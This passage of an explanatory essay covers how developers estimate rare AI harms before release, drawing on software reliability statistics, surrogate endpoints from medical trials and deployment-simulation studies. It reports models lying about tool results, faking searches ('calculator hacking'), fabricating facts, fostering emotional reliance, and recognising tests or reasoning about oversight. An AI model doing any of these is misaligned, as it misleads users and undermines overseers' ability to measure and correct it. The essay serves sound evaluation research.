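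*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so showing with the same confidence that self-driving cars are no worse for injuries would take about four million miles without one. Testing can therefore work quite well for serious harms that are not very rare.

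Conversations are much easier to test than cars because a developer can run millions of them in parallel. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could verify very low failure rates in a system that receives inputs slowly in use but quickly in a test. But it is hard to write three million conversations as varied as real ones and to grade them correctly. If they are all paraphrases of 1,000 originals, the developer may learn little more from them than from the originals alone.

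Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a program that hasn't failed yet will go on working. For an observer with no prior opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ clean ones is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run for as long again without failure. By the same formula, an assistant that has completed 1,000 test conversations without failure has a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance of completing the next million.

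This is rather pessimistic, because it assumes that, before testing, high failure rates are at least as likely as low ones. Someone who knows how the developer built the system may have good reason to expect better, but then most of their confidence comes from that reason and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that anyone who tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure, and wants even odds that it will run for a million more without one, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing starts.

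Combining safeguards can produce a very low failure rate, but only if they rarely fail on the same requests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests and a separate filter misses 1% of harmful answers. One dangerous request in 10,000 gets a harmful answer past the filter if the failures are independent, but one in 100 does if the filter misses exactly the harmful answers that the model gives. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. A request in teenage slang, for example, could confuse the model and the filter for the same reason. A developer therefore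 has to test the safeguards together, and the rule of three applies to the combination.

Another approach is to avoid needing such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. This limit led them to use separate safety mechanisms. A company takes a similar approach when it denies an agent write access to its payroll database.

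### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some researchers think testers can learn more from each question by asking it many times. A single reply is either harmful or not, but repeated replies let testers estimate the probability that the question will produce a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of questions.

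They turn each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that among the worst questions the score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to those ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst question in 10,000 would have a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. The developer could therefore estimate these risks before anyone has asked those questions.

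Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across their settings, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. It is less helpful to a developer whose forecast is close to its threshold, especially when about a third of forecasts are too low.

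The most important assumption is that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when the two differ, as they will if attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. Most of their misuse experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute but covers only some of the ways to give dangerous instructions. And they checked their forecasts on sets at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation, because a statistical model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may not be accurate for extremely rare ones, and testers can't check its accuracy for those.

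*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which uses the same forecasting method, notes that safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the shape of the tail. In that case, the forecast may still underestimate the worst case.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) worked on measuring the probability of a harmful reply to each question with less compute. They first showed that testing one reply per question can miss many questions that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when sampled once per question. After 10,000 replies per question, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%.

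Grading errors could inflate such figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies would produce at least one false flag for about 63% of the questions. But the actual judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of the questions when grading another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false flags probably don't explain most of the result unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's and Qwen's replies.

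To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected harmful replies from the altered version, and corrected for how much less likely the original was to give them. If the altered model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original repeatedly. They also found that an innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

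A school district can't alter the inside of a commercial model, but some methods need only the model's replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts, and repeat with a higher threshold. If one prompt in ten passes at each of three thresholds, and three in ten of the last group produce the target behaviour, its overall probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies, which waste computing. However, a program generates their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words, and they say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common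 a behaviour is in use. In the harm formula, the method therefore gives a precise f for a kind of request whose q is close to zero.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release. A developer could measure elicitation probabilities on the questions people actually send, refit the line as more arrive, and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk gets too high. By then, though, some of the people asking those questions would already be exposed to the risk.

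## When a substitute measure can replace the outcome

Medical researchers also need to know what a treatment will do before many people take it. A trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths can last years and need thousands of patients, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) defines a surrogate endpoint as a laboratory measurement or physical sign used in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. A benchmark score is a kind of surrogate endpoint when a developer uses it in place of measuring the harm a system causes in use.

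### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people's hearts produce premature beats. By the 1980s doctors knew that patients with these irregular rhythms were almost four times as likely to die of heart problems. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats, and the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias. Fleming and DeMets report that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they prolonged life.

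The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. In June 1987, 27 clinical centres began enrolling heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and mild or no symptoms, according to the registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Each patient first took a drug openly, so that doctors could see whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 recruits, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly assigned those 1,727 to continue on the drug or take a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. This design favoured the drugs, since everyone who received one had already responded to it.

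In April 1989 the researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on those drugs were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 755 patients on active drugs, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
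| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Moricizine stayed in the trial until August 1991, when excess deaths led the researchers to stop that part early too.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that earlier drug company records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the danger. Heart attack survivors often die even without the drug, so a doctor who loses one has little reason to suspect it. The excess deaths became visible only when researchers compared treated patients with similar patients on placebo. A developer that reads incident reports after a release has the same difficulty if it doesn't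 know how many incidents the old model would have caused among the same users.

Premature beats were correlated with death, but that correlation came from comparing different patients and didn't show what would happen if doctors suppressed the beats. Suppose 8% of patients with frequent premature beats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few. If the beats cause the deaths, a drug that suppresses the beats should lower the 8% towards 2%. But if severe heart damage causes both the beats and the deaths, the drug leaves the damage in place and the rate stays at 8%, or rises if the drug is toxic.

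Benchmark scores could mislead in the same way. Perhaps careful developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and also watch closely for misuse. Companies with higher refusal scores would then see less harm from their models, but a careless developer that copied only the refusal training might get a high score without the same reduction in harm.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. The main condition for this, in notation that later writers use, is

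f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

T is the true outcome, such as whether a patient dies. S is the surrogate, such as the number of premature beats, and Z is the treatment, here drug or placebo. f(T | S) is the probability of each outcome among patients with a given surrogate value, and f(T | S, Z) is that probability among those who also had a given treatment. The condition therefore requires that, once you know S, also knowing Z doesn't change the probability of T. In the example of the damaged heart, a patient with few premature beats has a 2% risk of death without the drug and an 8% risk with it, so the condition fails.

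The condition is useful because of what it rules out. For any treatment,

f(T | Z) = Σₛ f(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the surrogate. If Prentice's condition holds, Z drops out of the first factor, and the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing the surrogate. A treatment that leaves S alone must then leave T alone as well. Prentice adds that S must help to predict T, and that the changes in S must not cancel each other out in their effect on average risk.

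For AI, Z can be a change to a model, S its benchmark score and T harm in use. If the score is a valid surrogate, two versions with the same score should do the same amount of harm, however they got the score. Suppose an old version and a retrained one both refuse 95% of a benchmark's requests, but the old version leads to 20 serious harms per million conversations and the new one to 40. The score isn't a valid surrogate for comparing them, and a buyer who saw only the score would think they were equally safe.

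Prentice's condition applies imperfectly to benchmarks, because its surrogate (S) and true outcome (T) describe the same patient, whereas a benchmark score describes a model and harm happens to a user. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that without a shared unit like the patient, researchers have no natural way to check the condition.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments are being compared. Records of how much people smoke might be adequate for comparing two educational programmes against lung cancer, but not for comparing two drugs meant to prevent cancer directly. Similarly, a refusal score might be adequate for comparing two rounds of refusal training but useless for comparing two age checks, which keep children off a product without changing the model's replies. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often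 surrogates would qualify. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets wrote that a measure that correlates with an outcome is not necessarily a valid substitute for it, and they described four ways it can fail. In the simplest, the measure is only a by-product of whatever causes the harm. Suppose a developer counts flagged words in a model's replies, such as the names of poisons, and trains the model to use fewer of them. The model may start writing "the white powder from step two" instead, which lowers the count but leaves the instructions just as dangerous.

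A surrogate may also capture only one of several paths to the harm. Training could stop the homework assistant from giving suicide methods on request, which might save lives, but do nothing about long conversations in which it agrees with a pupil that life won't improve. A benchmark that tests only direct requests would then overstate the training's benefit.

The opposite mistake is to miss a benefit because the treatment works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of interferon gamma in children whose immune cells engulf germs but can't kill them. The drug cut serious infections by 70% without any detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria. The trial was originally planned to compare the groups on laboratory measures alone, which would have made an effective drug look useless. Similarly, giving distressed users a quick way to reach a human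 counsellor could prevent a good deal of harm without raising an AI system's refusal score, and a developer that looked only at the score might drop the feature.

Finally, the treatment may have other, unintended effects, which Fleming and DeMets thought was usually the most plausible explanation when a substitute measure fails. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In another trial, fluoride raised the density of women's lower spines by 35% but seems to have made their bones brittle, and fractures outside the spine rose from 24 to 72. Training an assistant to refuse more could also have an unintended effect if pupils then took their questions to a chatbot with no safeguards.

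Even when the surrogate lies on the only causal path to the outcome, a treatment may change the surrogate too little or too briefly to help patients. Similarly, a safety update could halve the rate of harmful replies for only a week before someone publishes a way around it.

Fleming and DeMets admitted that they could only speculate about which explanation applied to each failure, because nobody fully understood the diseases or the drugs, even in retrospect. A plausible explanation of why a surrogate should work is therefore weak evidence that it does, and researchers also need a record of how well it has predicted outcomes.

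### Comparing effects across many trials

Fleming and DeMets give such a record for the CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys. Treatment significantly improved the count in 7 of the 8 trials in which it delayed AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 in which it delayed neither. Someone who used the CD4 result to guess the clinical result would have been right in 9 of the 16 trials, little better than chance.

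Statisticians later turned this kind of comparison into a method. Each trial i supplies one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate, xᵢ, along the bottom and its effect on the outcome, yᵢ, up the side. They then fit a line,

yᵢ = a + bxᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the part of the effect on the outcome that the surrogate doesn't predict. If the points lie close to the line, the surrogate's result in a new trial is a good guide to the outcome. The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in y that x explains.

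Schultzberg proves that a measurement can pass Prentice's test within every trial and still fail this one, or fail Prentice's test and still pass this one. The first case can happen when the relation between S and T differs from trial to trial, so that a better score goes with less harm in one trial and more harm in another.

Schultzberg applies the method to products built on language models. Each update, such as a new prompt or a different model, counts as a trial. The surrogate is the change in an offline test score, and the outcome comes from an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. The outcomes measure product success, such as whether a support agent resolves a customer's problem, not harm.

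In a worked example with an R² of 0.6, a team releases an update without an A/B test only if the risk that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10%, which requires the score to rise by at least 2.94 percentage points. The team abandons updates whose score falls by at least 3.02 points and runs an A/B test on the rest. It releases 14% of updates without a test and abandons 6%, so 80% still need a test even though the surrogate is fairly good.

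Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 experiments with headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. R² was only 0.023. A headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to be released without a test, so every one went to an A/B test. The weak relation isn't surprising, since clarity and clicks are different things, but it shows that a precisely measured score can be nearly useless for predicting an outcome.

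To show that a benchmark can stand in for harm, a developer would need a record of many past changes, with the effect of each on both the benchmark and harm. Measuring the effect on harm takes a lot of data. Suppose a change halves serious harms from 20 to 10 per million conversations. The developer would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to find out which conversations led to harm, and all of this would add only one change to the record. In Schultzberg's simulations, teams with 100 past updates set a rule that exceeded its 5% error target about 20% of the time. With 400 updates, this fell to 6%.

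The changes would also have to be of a similar kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of updates in which the score does not predict the outcome within either group, yet R² is 0.81 when the groups are combined, because one group has both better scores and better outcomes on average. A developer that combined small prompt edits with replacements of the whole model could be misled this way. Comparing a benchmark with harm across very different models can mislead in the same way, even if the correlation is strong.

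Once a developer starts releasing high-scoring changes without a trial, it no longer learns whether high scores still predict good outcomes. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of those changes anyway.

### Why HIV viral load succeeded

Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, has a much better record than the CD4 count. FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) explains that an advisory committee accepted it in 1997, after analyses of more than 5,000 patients in multiple trials. Larger early falls in viral load were associated with a lower risk of illness and death across different drug combinations and stages of the disease.

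*Collaborative Analyses*, a presentation by former FDA official Murray, compares 13 trials, 11 of which found a clinical benefit. Every treatment that cut viral load to about a half or a third of the control group's level also benefited patients. This link has a good causal explanation, because the virus causes the disease, and a drug that stops it from copying itself also stops it from evolving resistance.

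How long the viral load stayed down also mattered. In one company's data, patients whose response lasted less than a month had 68% of the risk of those who didn't respond, while those whose response lasted more than 142 days had 29%. The FDA came to expect evidence of at least 48 weeks of suppression for full approval. This largely answers the worry Fleming and DeMets raised in 1996 about brief effects from the newest HIV drugs.

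Blood pressure is a more limited success. Fleming and DeMets considered it reliable for judging low-dose diuretics, because trials had shown that these drugs both lowered blood pressure and reduced strokes and heart attacks. They thought it could mislead about newer kinds of drug, which might have other effects on the heart.

Even viral load replaced only the measure of benefit. The FDA still wanted safety data, and most early approvals relied on data from at least 400 to 500 patients who had taken the drug for about six months, because a blood test for the virus doesn't measure a drug's other effects on the body. Safety benchmarks are a harder case because developers use them to stand in for the side effects themselves.

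### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so a five-year trial can still guide doctors when it ends. An AI developer may replace a model before a study of its harms is finished, and the old relation between benchmark score and harm may not hold for the new model. Developers can also train directly on a benchmark, and a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). However, they can randomise millions of users at little cost, which no drug company can do.

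Medicine also has a single measure that covers many harms, which is total deaths. The arrhythmia trial was about sudden death from arrhythmia, but the researchers recorded deaths from every cause, so they noticed that 11 patients on the drugs had died of shock after another heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. AI has no equivalent measure. Fraud, self-harm and lost learning need separate records, and a benchmark that predicts one may not predict the others.

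Those records are often poor. Deaths are officially registered, but a company that can read a pupil's whole conversation with its assistant usually can't see what the pupil did afterwards. Even researchers who compare forecasts with a model's behaviour after release are measuring what the model did, not the harm that resulted.

Fleming and DeMets thought surrogates worked best in early trials, for deciding which treatments to test in a large trial with real outcomes. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes a similar sequence of stages for medical AI. A school district could do the same to test whether an AI assistant helps pupils learn. It could use a benchmark to reject the worst assistants, give the best one to a randomly chosen half of its classes for a year, and compare exam results. Suicide is too rare for one district to study this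 way, so a study would need to pool records from many districts and make someone responsible for following up the pupils.

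## Whether test scores predict behaviour after release

A developer can check part of the link between tests and harm within weeks. It has records of what its models write to users, so it can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, release the model, and count how often it does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed attempt by researchers at OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, uses an unreleased model to replay real past conversations.

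Suppose a pupil asked the current homework assistant three questions last week. The developer keeps the conversation up to the third question, deletes the assistant's reply to that question and has the new model write its own. Doing this with hundreds of thousands of conversations shows roughly what the new model would have written if pupils had used it last week.

### How deployment simulation works

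The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
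4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the instructions for the AI grader of each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two sets of rates.

The sample contains each kind of request about as often as pupils send it, so nobody has to guess what they will ask. The forecast therefore directly estimates qₖfₖ, the product of exposure and failure rate in the formula for expected harm.

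The new model writes only one reply per conversation, after earlier replies written by the old model. If a new assistant agreed with a gloomy student a little more each evening, single replies might not show it. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but such gradual changes may be too rare to affect an average much.

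The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The first forecast used old conversations with GPT-5 to predict the next release, so the four releases gave three forecasts. The GPT-5.4 forecast covered 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others involved misleading the user, for instance by inventing a tool's results. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecast without seeing the outcomes and reconstructed the two earlier ones afterwards.

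The study compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to use Challenging Prompts, a test set already included in OpenAI's system cards and made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

### Forecasts and real rates

The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting which problems would get worse, which a developer may want to know first. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misbehaviour, for which no difficult prompts exist, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

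Of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts, three were about extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the predicted change was zero, which counted as wrong each time. Excluding these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9.

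According to the published rates for disallowed content, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. For someone deciding whether to act on a warning, this is probably more useful than the simulation's accuracy on the rates that did change that much, because a developer knows the forecasts before release but not which rates will change.

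Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
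| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The developer would have expected this old problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled, making it 21 times more common than forecast.

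Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all three forecasts and 20 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5-fold. An error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 for a real rate of 10.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Anyone who knew that models fabricate facts more often than they praise extremists could get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model. In the published rates for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the outcome has a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecast and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

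The formal comparison also failed to show an advantage. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p with

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where N is the number of real replies they checked and K the number with the misbehaviour. A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change on 11 of 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if either method had been equally likely to win each kind by the observed margin, chance alone would have favoured the simulation at least this much 66% of the time.

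This score gives most weight to common behaviour. The simulation's large success on lying about tools and its large miss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out. It fell behind mainly because of calculator hacking, but it would still have been slightly behind without that error, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual miss.

Assuming that rates will stay the same can never warn anyone of a change. The simulation came closer to the real rate than that assumption did for 8 of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore more useful for spotting large changes than for estimating fairly steady rates.

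The evidence that simulation gives better rates than difficult prompts is modest. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first forecasts scored better than the difficult prompts on 7 of 9 kinds (p = 0.13), and the revised ones on 8 of 9 (p = 0.006). The researchers later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. After correction, the simulation was ahead on 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), and they say nobody should call this result confirmatory. They deserve credit for publishing all of this.

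The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage because their results are failure rates on hard cases, which had to be converted into expected rates in real use. The researchers did this by fitting a line for each kind of content to data from only three earlier models. A developer with data from more models might get better forecasts from the same prompts.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by simulating it on its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. If r(5.4 → 5.2) is GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, then

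forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor is the error from changed conversations, and the second is the error from an unrealistic simulation. They can cancel out, so if changed conversations halve a forecast and a faulty tool doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation. A perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated their replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference, but only later forecasts can show how much the fix helps. A developer can run part of this check before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with that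 model's known rates.

Tools are a harder problem, especially for agents. An agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files, and those files will have changed since the original session. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it was then, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services.

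They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent, Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a better judge or a newer agent might still find differences.

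Changes in the conversations were a smaller source of error here, though they may not always be. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Users aren't the only possible cause, because OpenAI changes its instructions to a model while it is in use. Whatever the cause, a single rate for each model leaves out much of this variation, and the researchers now think that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Old conversations would also be a poor guide if a new version of the homework assistant could speak or control a pupil's browser.

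### What the forecasts leave out

The simulation can't find failures that don't occur in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known kind, so with about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could claim to detect only new kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies.

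Even that limit assumes that the automated audit detects any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is a single retrospective success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it in a simulation of that model. The researchers knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in these releases, so they couldn't test the audit on a second case.

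The researchers also limited the study to conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, OpenAI's staff, any conversation with an attached file, and all use of the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. If a supplier had built the district's homework assistant on GPT-5.4, the study would have missed all of its conversations. It would also have missed any ChatGPT conversation in which a pupil uploaded a photograph of a worksheet.

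The method predicts how often a grader will flag a reply. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If the self-harm grader missed half of all unsafe replies, for example, the forecast and the measured rate could both be 5 in 100,000 when the true rate was 10 in 100,000. For deceptive behaviour, graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to judge what it intended. If a new model's reasoning stopped showing this, the forecast and the measured rate could both fall even if the model was just as deceptive.

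Flagged replies also differ in how much harm they do, if any. An unsafe answer about self-harm counts once whether the user was a novelist, someone testing the chatbot or a 13-year-old in danger, so a developer would have to estimate severity separately.

### Whether the simulation looks like a test

A realistic set of conversations isn't enough to predict how a model will behave in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of recognition in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the scenario's story.

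| Sign of recognition | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Remark about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests included mathematics problems, coding tasks, and tests of scheming and reward hacking. They were often recognisable as tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. When the model mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. A homework assistant might therefore mistake ordinary use for testing unusually often.

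All three rates were slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that they differ because tool errors and other surprises prompt models to mention tests.

These results are encouraging for chat, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that its predecessor began, and the new model may be better at noticing oddities. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a session is artificial even when the task came from a real user.

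### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate exposure. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

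*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. WildChat rates correlated with real-world rates at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate. An outside auditor could use these forecasts to tell a very common problem from a very rare one, but not to check whether a rate is just below a developer's threshold.

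The six kinds of misbehaviour most related to agents, such as lying about tools, had prediction errors about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of those in the sample contain at most two user messages, and some 3% contain only a greeting. It is surprising that such conversations predict as much as they do.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, then compared the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. One explanation is that models' behaviour in ordinary conversations gives some indication of how they behave when the stakes are high. Another is that Petri's overall scores largely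 reflect common faults such as poor judgement about refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. If it is the second, a buyer can't learn much about rare, serious failures from either method.

### Other comparisons with real use

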